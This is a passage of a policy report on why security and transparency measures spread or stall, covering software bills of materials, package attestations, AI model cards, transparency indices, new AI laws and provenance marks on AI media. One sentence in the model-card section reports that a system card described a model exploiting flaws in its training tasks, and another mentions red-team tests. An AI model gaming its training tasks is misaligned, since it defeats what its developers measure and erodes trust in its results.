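Recording a user's opt-out often did little to reduce tracking. Aziz and Wilson looked for tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to an outside company. They tried opting out through GPC, through the buttons in consent banners, and by setting the industry formats directly. With each method, only 5–7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels, and 29–38% loaded as many as before or more. In normal browsing, 82.7% of advertisers never received the user's choice in either format. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, because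 sites can still share data with contractors that promise not to use it for themselves, and outsiders can't see those contracts.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) seems to have spread much further than Do Not Track because it has legal force. Regulators will probably have to keep enforcing it, since a site doesn't gain more from obeying as other sites join, and there may be no point at which adoption sustains itself. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal. If many more people send one, obeying it will cost sites more.

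### The cases compared

In the table, one side can gain alone if its benefit doesn't depend on what the other side adopts.

| Protection | Who pays | Who benefits | Can one side gain alone? | Gatekeeper or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Website owners and hosts | Visitors and owners | Yes, since browsers already supported it | Browser makers, and card companies for merchants |
| Certificate Transparency | Certificate authorities and log operators | Domain owners and web users | Partly, since incomplete logs already exposed mistakes | Chrome, then Safari and Firefox |
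| DNSSEC | Domain owners and resolver operators | Domain owners and their visitors | No | US rules for some federal agencies |
| DANE for email | Domain owners, hosts and mail services | People sending and receiving mail | No | No strong gatekeeper, but some hosts switched it on for customers |
| IPsec | Both ends of the connection | Both ends | Yes within an organisation, but not between strangers | IT departments, for their own staff |
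| RPKI: signing | Address holders | Address holders and people trying to reach them | Only once carriers check | Some cloud companies, and China's national registry |
| RPKI: checking | Network operators | Their customers and address holders | Only once holders sign | Large carriers, which filter for smaller networks |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Domain owners and mail services | Mainly people receiving mail | No | Google and Yahoo, which require a record but not a blocking policy |
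| Do Not Track | Websites and advertisers | Web users | No | California law, which required only disclosure |
| Global Privacy Control | Websites and advertisers | Web users | No | Laws in California and at least eleven other states |

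## Did government purchasing rules make software bills of materials useful?

A government buys so much software that it can act as a gatekeeper for its suppliers. From 2021, the US government used its purchasing to promote the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and buyers usually can't see which ones. A simplified SBOM for a billing program could have three lines:

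```
ExampleBilling 3.2 | producer: Example Ltd
ReportMaker 1.4    | producer: Sample GmbH | used by: ExampleBilling 3.2
log4j-core 2.14.1  | producer: Apache Software Foundation | used by: ReportMaker 1.4
```

The first two components are invented, but log4j-core is real, and many programs use it to record events. In December 2021, a severe flaw in it, known as Log4Shell, became public. In *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025) point out that organisations with SBOMs could quickly check whether their software contained a vulnerable version.

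SBOMs don't help a buyer much if only some suppliers provide them. Suppose a hospital runs 100 programs, and 20 of them contain the same flawed component. If half the suppliers provide SBOMs, and each SBOM has an 80% chance of listing the component when the program contains it, the hospital finds about 8 of the 20. It still has to investigate the other 92 programs, because each either has no SBOM or has one that may be incomplete. If every supplier provided a complete SBOM, the hospital would find all 20 and could ignore the other 80.

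The hospital's tools also have to recognise the component. If one supplier writes "log4j-core" and another writes "Apache Logging", a simple search for one name misses the other. Suppliers also depend on each other's lists, since Example Ltd may not know what is inside ReportMaker unless Sample GmbH tells it. A supplier benefits from knowing its own components, but much of the benefit goes to its customers.

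### What US agencies had to ask for

In May 2021, after attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, Executive Order 14028 called for stricter security in software that the government buys. It listed SBOMs among the things suppliers should provide. Two months later, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published the minimum elements of an SBOM, which included seven data fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its relationship to other components, the author of the list and the time of writing.

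The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy, followed in 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, which it amended in 2023 with M-23-16. Agencies had to obtain signed statements from software producers, who attested that their own development practices were secure. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the standard form that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, developed for these statements.

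M-22-18 required the signed statement across the government but let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well, so it was a weak, partial mandate for SBOMs from the start. Researchers often overstate the rules by describing SBOMs as compulsory. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), for example, states that anyone who wants to work with the federal government needs to produce SBOMs.

On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, rescinded both memoranda, ending agencies' common duty to collect signed statements. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set security policies that suit their own risks. They may still use the standard form. SBOMs remained optional, but agencies may write contracts that require a current one on request. For cloud platforms, such a contract should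 cover the software running in production.

OMB called the earlier processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance before real investment in security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the change as a shift away from a standardised government-wide approach. Suppliers may now face a different request from each agency, or none. The government therefore loses much of the advantage of being one very large customer, because suppliers have less reason to build a single process that would also serve their private customers.

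The rule for medical devices is stricter. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, a manufacturer applying to sell an internet-capable device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM. The FDA can refuse an application without one. Congress wrote this requirement into law, so M-26-05 did not affect it. But the law requires the manufacturer to send the SBOM to the FDA, and a hospital needs its own copy to search for a flawed component.

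### Europe's version

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, whoever buys them. According to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including drawing up an SBOM as part of the product's technical documentation, apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers that don't comply risk fines and losing access to the EU market.

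The Act requires the SBOM to cover at least the top-level components. In the billing example, Example Ltd could list ReportMaker and leave out log4j-core, the component with the flaw. Authorities can demand the SBOM, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it or give it to customers. Authorities are therefore the only relying parties guaranteed access, and buyers have to negotiate for a copy.

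Some suppliers are preparing early. More than a year before the deadline, wolfSSL, which makes encryption software for small devices, added a command that generates an SBOM as part of the normal build process (Ishikiriyama, 2026, *wolfSSL 5.9.4 Introduces Automated SBOM Generation for CRA Compliance*). One supplier is weak evidence about the market, but generating an SBOM automatically for each new version takes almost no extra work, so customers outside Europe may get them too.

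US guidance now recommends more detail than European law requires. In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner organisations in the US and abroad published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which recommends listing every component, including components of components. It also adds fields such as each component's licence and hash, and the SBOM author's signature, which lets a recipient confirm that nobody altered the list. The guidance creates no new requirements and does not cover checking whether an SBOM is accurate or complete, so recipients have to find missing components some other way.

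### How many firms make SBOMs, and how many use them?

In *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) report on interviews with 61 practitioners at nine companies in 2022 and 2023. They scored each company's adoption of each task from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted). Automated security scanning averaged 0.97, delivering SBOMs averaged 0.19, and using SBOMs from others averaged 0.03. An average of 0.03 would result if one of the nine companies had just begun a pilot and the other eight had done nothing.

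These companies were unusually interested in the subject and had made special efforts to secure their software supply or meet the executive order. Even so, some interviewees may have regarded SBOMs and attestations as compliance "checkboxes" that nobody strictly enforced. The interviews are several years old, though, and SBOM production seems to have grown a little since. Williams and Migues also cite a 2025 industry assessment in which 21% of 121 organisations had adopted the activity that corresponds to delivering SBOMs. The assessment had no matching item for using them.

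*Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) reports that an earlier survey, by the Linux Foundation in 2022, found that 20% of organisations were producing SBOMs and 40% were using them. The production figure is close to the smaller study's, but the figure for use is much higher. The survey relied on organisations' own answers, and "using" could cover anything from opening a file once to checking every purchase. The interviewers in the smaller study asked several people at most companies about the same task, so its low figure is probably closer to the truth for routine use.

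SBOMs are rare among open-source projects. Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 GitHub repositories, most of them chosen for their popularity, and found SBOMs made for security or compliance in 152, or 0.56%. The share among popular projects may be lower, because the researchers found 198 of the repositories by searching for SBOM files. They couldn't count SBOMs that companies send privately to customers. Volunteers who give their software away also have no government contracts to lose. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites a finding that only 46% of projects using SBOM generators published an SBOM.

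The 2021 guidance accepted three file formats, which could have split the market. Developers have since largely dropped one of them, SWID. Soeiro and colleagues collected 78,612 distinct SBOM files from public code and found none in SWID. The newest format, CycloneDX, was the most common, ahead of SPDX. CISA removed SWID from its list in 2026.

### Two tools, two lists

A buyer can rely on an SBOM only if the tool that made it found the right components, and tools can differ widely. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) reports that Imtiaz and colleagues ran nine scanners on the same application and got counts of vulnerable components ranging from 17 to 332. Some of this difference comes from the scanners' databases of known flaws, so the range exaggerates how much the scanners disagree about which components are present.

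More recent tests looked at the SBOMs themselves. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared tools on JavaScript and Rust projects and found that their component lists differed substantially. When a project had no lockfile, the file that records the exact version of each component, the lists differed even more or came out empty. No tool filled in the supplier, although this was one of the seven original fields. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate for suppliers and licences. It traced many of the errors to missing or inconsistent information in the projects, which a better tool couldn't entirely fix.

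The tests don't support CISA's claim that recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate because of technical progress since 2021. *Mind the Gap* also warns that manufacturers will use these same tools to comply with the European law and may be unable to tell that the resulting SBOMs are inadequate.

Recipients have trouble using even good SBOMs. At a US government summit in July 2025, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants said that an SBOM alone is only data and that they need other sources to act on it. For instance, an SBOM may list a flawed component when the program never runs the flawed part. Suppliers can publish a standard notice saying so, but participants said companies don't do this unless a customer tells them to. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* also describes customers who receive SBOMs and don't know what to do with them.

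So far, the US push seems to have produced few SBOMs and little improvement in security. Its clearest achievement may be the tools for making SBOMs. Summit participants recalled that no such tools existed in 2021, and that by 2025 the tools could come close to producing good SBOMs, with some effort. Government demand probably helped, although the rules never required most suppliers to deliver an SBOM or most agencies to read one. Some firms may have responded much faster to flaws like Log4Shell because they had SBOMs, but none of these studies compared response times with and without them.

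### Signing built into the publishing tools

Software developers have adopted attestations, which record where and how a project built each package, much faster than software bills of materials and with little pressure from governments. Programmers download most open-source components from package registries, and two of these, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, now support attestations.

Signing used to require developers to create a private key and protect it for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes this work:

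1. The system that builds the package proves its identity to Sigstore with a login that it already has, for example from GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to this identity and soon expires.
3. The build system signs the package or its attestation with the temporary key.
4. A public log records the signature, so others can check it after the certificate has expired.

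When PyPI (2024) reviewed its older signatures, it found that neither the registry nor users could verify many of them. PyPI now checks each attestation during upload and rejects it if the check fails. This makes the registry a relying party from the first day, even if no user checks the attestations.

Most developers also don't need to do anything extra. Under "trusted publishing", a registry accepts packages directly from a project's automated build system, so the project doesn't have to store a password-like token that thieves could steal. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) expected that most projects already publishing to PyPI this way would not have to change anything. npm introduced attestations in April 2023 as an option that developers had to select. Since July 2025, it has created them automatically for projects that use trusted publishing, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing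 with OIDC is generally available* (2025). This is bundling, because developers adopt trusted publishing for its own benefits and get the attestations as well.

PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads that year had an attestation. Just over 20% of uploaded files came through trusted publishing, so most of those files probably had an attestation. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found attestations for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Both samples include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, so the share among all npm packages is probably lower.

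Ease of signing doesn't fully explain adoption. Two other registries, RubyGems and Maven Central, also accept Sigstore signatures, but Santos-Grueiro found them on only 5.9% and 0.1% of sampled releases, respectively. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* judged trusted publishing not yet ready for critical projects. It also criticized the need for npm developers to set it up by hand for each package, since many maintain hundreds.

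### Few installers check the attestations

An attestation protects a user only if something acts on it before the package runs. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has offered a check that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. This helps because an attacker with a stolen password often can't reproduce the project's usual attestation. The check is off by default. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on, and 37.1% of them exempted at least some releases.

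The exemptions are understandable. With the check on, 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages failed to install, 14 of them because of a single release of semver. That component has about a billion downloads a week. In 2023, a maintainer fixed a security flaw in an older version of semver and published the fix by hand, without an attestation. Newer versions already had attestations, so pnpm flags the fix as a possible takeover. Site owners face the same problem with DNSSEC, where missing evidence can mean an attack or an honest mistake.

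Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 real attacks that used stolen credentials. The check would have caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding their own evidence. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41, since registries usually removed them within hours. A user can adopt this rule even if nobody else does. But it relies on somebody else finding the malicious release in the meantime, so it might work less well if everyone waited.

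Valid attestations don't make a package safe, either. In May 2026, attackers took over the TanStack project's genuine publishing process and released 84 malicious packages with valid attestations, according to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used attestation framework. Attestations can still help after an attack. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that investigators used them to trace what had happened to Ultralytics, a popular Python package.

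### Lists and signatures for AI models

An AI bill of materials extends the SBOM to models and data. It can record which model a product contains, which earlier model its developer adapted, and which datasets the developer used for training. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned or unlawfully collected, buyers could search these records for affected products, as they could search SBOMs for log4j-core.

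In May 2026, CISA and agencies from the other G7 countries published minimum elements for software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI. The general SBOM guidance that followed in July doesn't add any AI fields, but it notes that model cards, which developers use to describe their models, may contain useful information. The CycloneDX and SPDX file formats can already describe machine-learning models, CycloneDX since version 1.5 and SPDX since version 3.0.

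Use of these features seems to be at an early stage. In April 2025, none of the 336 SPDX files that Novikov and colleagues found used version 3.0. Just over half of the 284 CycloneDX files used a version that can describe models, but the study didn't examine whether any did. Trent argues that AI also makes ordinary SBOMs harder to keep complete, because coding assistants add code and components that the lists often miss. In an interview with Schleifer (2026, *Software Transparency Is Changing*), SBOM pioneer Allan Friedman said that knowing what is inside software is only the beginning.

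Recipients mostly have to check an AI bill of materials themselves, which is harder than checking an ordinary SBOM. A buyer can scan a program for components that the supplier left out, but a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, don't contain a readable list of the training data. Unless an auditor gets access to the developer's records, the buyer has to take the developer's word for what data was used.

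Model signing has a narrower purpose, which is to let users check that a downloaded model is the one its developer released. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a signing tool in April 2025, with contributions from Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. The tool hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes with Sigstore or an ordinary key. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

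The tool protects only users who check a model's signature after downloading it. Sites that distribute models could check signatures during upload, as PyPI does for attestations, and the software that loads a model could refuse altered files. Either measure would protect users who have never heard of model signing, but it wouldn't detect a model that its developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the developer would sign it like any other.

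## Why did model cards spread, and how much do they tell?

A model card is a document that describes an AI model, including who made it, what it is for and how it performed in tests. Model cards became common with almost no government encouragement, while software bills of materials stayed rare after years of it. Most model cards contain much less than their inventors proposed.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, introduced the format, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. One of their examples was the graduate student Joy Buolamwini, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Such errors came to light only after companies had put the models into use, because developers published little about how well their models worked for different people. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a card of one or two pages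 with nine sections:

- **Model details:** the developer, date, version, type and licence.
- **Intended use:** what the model is for, and what it is unsuitable for.
- **Factors:** groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance.
- **Metrics:** how the developer measured performance, and why.
- **Evaluation data:** the data used in the tests.
- **Training data:** the data used to build the model.
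- **Quantitative analyses:** the results for each group, and for combinations of groups.
- **Ethical considerations.**
- **Caveats and recommendations.**

The main point of model cards was to report results separately for each group. Suppose a smile detector correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 test photos, or 95%. If 900 of the photos show lighter-skinned people and it gets 873 of those right (97%), it gets only 77 of the 100 photos of darker-skinned people right (77%). The overall figure doesn't show this gap. Results for combinations of groups matter too, because a model can do fairly well for women and for Black people on average but badly for Black women.

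A single card can be useful by itself, as when it warns a buyer that a model doesn't work on very short texts. Comparing two models is harder, because both cards must cover the same subjects and report the same tests. If one developer tests its smile detector on blurry photos and another uses studio portraits, the buyer can't tell which detector is better. Comparison therefore has a network effect, because each card becomes more useful for it as more developers report the same tests.

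Mitchell and colleagues hoped that users could compare models once cards became standard. But they let developers adapt the sections to each model, leave out training data details they could not provide, and keep proprietary methods private. A developer could therefore adopt the format without making its model comparable with anyone else's.

### How the card became a model's public page

Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models, did the most to spread the format. Its *Model Cards* explains that the card is the README file in a model's repository, the folder that holds its files. Developers who share a model usually want a page to introduce it, and the card serves as that page on Hugging Face.

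A few structured lines at the top of a model card can give the model's language, licence and training datasets. Hugging Face's site sorts models by these lines, according to the company's *Building a model card*. This is a form of bundling, since a developer who fills them in makes the model easier to find. Hugging Face also provides a button that inserts a blank template and has released a tool for writing cards without programming. Mitchell later moved from Google to Hugging Face and helped write its guide to the format.

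*Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) lists early cards for large models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, as well as a "system card" for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. A system card describes a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. The leading AI companies now publish one, or something similar, with their major releases.

Model cards differ widely in what they cover. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared five of them in *AI Transparency Atlas*. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported the most extensive safety tests, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 detailed the risks of agents and cases where the model exploited flaws in its training tasks. Google's card for Gemini 3 covered training data and sustainability, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental footprint.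 A reader can learn a lot from any of these cards but may not be able to rank the five models on a particular risk.

### What did developers gain from writing cards?

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers of popular models may have more time and more reason to write cards, so this doesn't show that cards attract users.

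To test the effect of a card, the researchers picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the study's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, taking 40 minutes per card on average. The researchers added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group.

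Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while their control group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in their control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect on the 26 models. But Thanksgiving, on 24 November that year, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the control group's downloads covered the same holiday.

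The experiment gives weak evidence that a card brings more users. It was small, its two halves gave conflicting results, and it tested cards written by a specialist, which were about three times as long as the average card on the site.

Among models that are already popular, a more detailed card doesn't seem to bring more downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Differences in downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly the cards covered safety and related topics.

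Cards could also reduce how many questions users ask. *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* (2025) analysed 11,278 discussions on Hugging Face and found that a card following the standard template could have answered 42.5% of the questions. Most of the benefit would have gone to users rather than developers, because 40.1% of the questions had received no reply and the others took little effort to answer.

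Reputation seems to matter most to developers that sell to other businesses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic survey, scores major AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all mainly serve businesses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that a business building a product on a model asks more questions than a consumer would because it takes on some of the model's risks. But having business customers doesn't ensure openness, since Amazon, which the paper puts in the same category, scored only 39.

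### Which sections do developers leave empty?

Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 model cards for keywords that indicate each section. The table gives the share of cards in which they found each section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
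| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Model card sections on training were becoming more common, while most other sections were becoming rarer. Developers who reported test results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set rather than the separate results that Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

In a Hugging Face survey, model card writers agreed that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. The section on environmental impact was the rarest, and model-building tools automatically wrote 542 of the 639 examples. Tools can therefore fill in a section that developers would otherwise skip, just as automation helped websites get certificates, but no tool can yet measure all of a model's limitations.

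Cards have since become nearly universal among popular models. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Many of these fields contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of how the model was tested. Developers also rarely disclosed in a standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's output, so users couldn't tell where its safety behaviour came from.

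Inconsistent headings make model cards even harder to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the five large companies' documents and 100 cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names. Software can't easily gather the same fact from many cards when developers put it under different headings.

Open models don't necessarily come with full documentation either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. But developers can document much more if they plan for it. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42, but the Swiss model Apertus 70B, which its developers designed with the Act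 in mind, scored 38.

### Are AI companies becoming less open?

The average score in the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of this fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Four of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition were not in the 2024 edition, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, had the lowest scores at 14 each. Among the nine companies in both editions, the reported changes average to a fall of only about 6 points.

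The questions also changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, and many became stricter. All nine of these companies prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. The researchers had to search for public information about the other two, and such searches can miss things a company would have disclosed in its own report.

Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named its cloud provider in 2024 but not in 2025, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than the year before, while IBM and Writer scored much higher.

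Companies disclose more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the thirteen published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't rule out that a high score came from answers the training data already contained. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, while developers may be sued over the risks they report.

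Even the studies that measure openness are hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues, who used language models to judge whether public documents covered each subject, put xAI at around 80%, while the Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety and critical risks. The Index requires more specific facts and includes many questions about data, computing power and usage. Both scores could be fair, since they measure different things, but neither shows by itself how open xAI is.

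### What do the new laws require?

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties set to follow a year later. Developers can comply by signing and following an EU code of practice written by 13 independent experts. Wan and colleagues report that by December 2025, seven of the companies in the Index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information they document, so much of it may never reach the public.

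The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign the code. The EU's AI Office provides a template for the summary. This requirement looks more likely than the code to produce comparable public information, because every developer has to address the same questions.

Companies that signed the code scored 11 points higher in the Index than those that didn't. The code probably didn't cause this difference, because it came out while the researchers were already collecting their data. But Wan and colleagues see some influence on what companies write about. For example, Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code, to its safety framework. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the code.

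California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes two of its requirements. Developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce risks, and produce confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law does not directly require checks by outside evaluators.

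SB 53 also requires a public report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can put all of this in a model card or system card. Readers should be able to compare the basic facts, but the risk assessments will be harder to compare because each developer follows its own framework.

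Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds no clear path to enforcing it. It also warns that developers may rationally choose to break disclosure rules if complying would reveal evidence for a copyright or privacy case against them. Such cases can be expensive, as when Anthropic settled one over copyright for $1.5 billion.

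### Did model cards spread because they demand so little?

A developer can meet the expectation of having a card by writing a few lines, and the sections that take the most thought are often missing. The Transparency Index requires far more and has had trouble keeping participants. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies researchers contacted submitted a report, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. One company said its team was too busy, but the report had 100 questions in both years, so the amount of work can't fully explain the drop.

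System cards suggest that voluntary reporting can be detailed. The leading AI companies publish a great deal in them, including some unflattering results, though they choose which subjects to cover. Hugging Face never tried a stricter format for model cards, so we can't compare one with the flexible format. The card's use as the model's public page may explain its spread just as well as the little effort it takes to write.

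A thin format can still be useful later, because lawmakers can add requirements to an existing document. California's SB 53 does this by accepting model cards and system cards. The legislature noted that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). Similarly, the EU introduced a common format for social media platforms' content moderation reports, which had varied widely in scope and detail, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026).

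The new laws will have less effect on the many smaller models on Hugging Face, because the duties to disclose safety risks mostly apply to models trained with enormous computing power. Hugging Face could refuse to list smaller models whose cards lack certain fields. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 essential fields in a form that software can read, which would at least solve the problem of the 97 headings.

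If model card fields were compulsory, developers might fill them with empty answers, just as many domain owners responded to email rules by publishing policies that block nothing. In the 2022 data, 89% of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models included a disclaimer. A requirement to report the result of a named test would be harder to meet with a stock sentence and would let users compare models. But developers would first have to agree on the test, and some would have to publish worse results than a competitor's.

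## Why do provenance marks on AI media so often fail to reach the viewer?

Provenance marks are meant to show whether an AI made a particular file, such as a video someone sees online, which a model card can't do because it describes only the model. Some marks are signed records attached to the file, and others are invisible watermarks in the picture, sound or text. Leading AI developers now use both, yet in tests social media platforms have often shown viewers no sign of either.

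The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees it, so people often call the standard C2PA.

### From the camera to the screen

A photo or video with Content Credentials goes through up to five steps:

1. The camera or AI generator writes a record of how it made the file, such as the camera model or the name of the AI system. It adds a hash of the content and signs the record.
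2. If someone edits the file, a program that supports the standard adds a signed entry describing the changes and keeps the earlier record.
3. The user uploads the file to a platform, which usually converts it to the platform's own format.
4. The platform's software checks the signature, the signer's certificate and whether the hash still matches the content.
5. The platform shows a label and may let viewers open the full record.

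The signature on a provenance record reveals any change to the record but can't stop someone from deleting the whole record. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and so does converting the file with software that copies only the picture. If someone edits the file in a program that ignores the standard, the hash in the record no longer matches the file and the check fails.

An invisible watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID, for example, makes small changes to an image that people don't notice but a detector can recognise. Such a mark can survive conversions and screenshots that remove an attached record, although heavy editing may destroy it. It holds much less information than a signed record. Anyone can read Content Credentials with free software because the standard is public, but reading a watermark requires a matching detector, which fewer people have.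 In October 2025, neither Google nor OpenAI offered the public a detector for its watermark, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

### Why every step matters

Suppose cameras and AI generators sign 60% of files, 30% of the signed files keep their provenance record through upload, and platforms display half of the surviving records. Viewers then see a mark on 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9% of files. The table shows how improving different steps changes that percentage. All the numbers are illustrative.

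| Change | Signed | Kept through upload | Displayed | Files with a visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| Sign every file | 100% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Display every surviving record | 60% | 30% | 100% | 18% |
| Keep 90% of records | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| Raise all three to 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Signing every file adds only six percentage points, because platforms still lose most of the records. Retention has the most room to improve because it starts lowest. The losses also compound when people copy media between platforms. If 30% of records survive one upload, only 9% survive two.

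Platforms can use a watermark to recognise a file that has lost its record. Suppose the signed files also carry a watermark, and platforms can detect it in 80% of the files that lost their record. Platforms could then recognise 86% of the signed files instead of 30%, and viewers would see a mark on about 26% of all files. But each platform would need access to the right detectors and a reason to run them.

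### Who supports the marks?

Few cameras and phones sign what they capture. Sony added signing to some of its cameras in June 2025, and Google added it to the Pixel 10 phone that August, according to Make Influence, a marketing site. Adobe Photoshop has supported Content Credentials since 2021.

Support among AI developers is wider but uneven. OpenAI attached Content Credentials to videos from its Sora app, but The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the version for software developers added neither the credentials nor a visible watermark. Adobe (2024) listed Amazon's image generator among the tools that would attach credentials. SynthID has also spread beyond Google. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in making watermarking tools work across companies.

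In May 2024, TikTok became the first social media company to agree to label AI content using Content Credentials, as Fortune (2024) reported. Meta and LinkedIn made similar promises that year. In October, YouTube began using the credentials to show that a camera had captured a video and that nobody had altered its sound or images, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). Twitter, now X, belonged to the coalition behind the credentials until Elon Musk bought the company.

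Browsers can do less to spread provenance marks than they did to spread HTTPS. A browser could check credentials on the pages it opens, but it can't recover credentials that a platform has already deleted, and many people watch videos in the platforms' own apps instead of a browser.

The coalition has hundreds of members, but a company's membership is weak evidence that viewers will see provenance marks. Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on its steering committee, yet each owns a platform that did poorly in at least one of the tests below.

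### What happened to marked test files?

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed a notice, and viewers had to open the description to see it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

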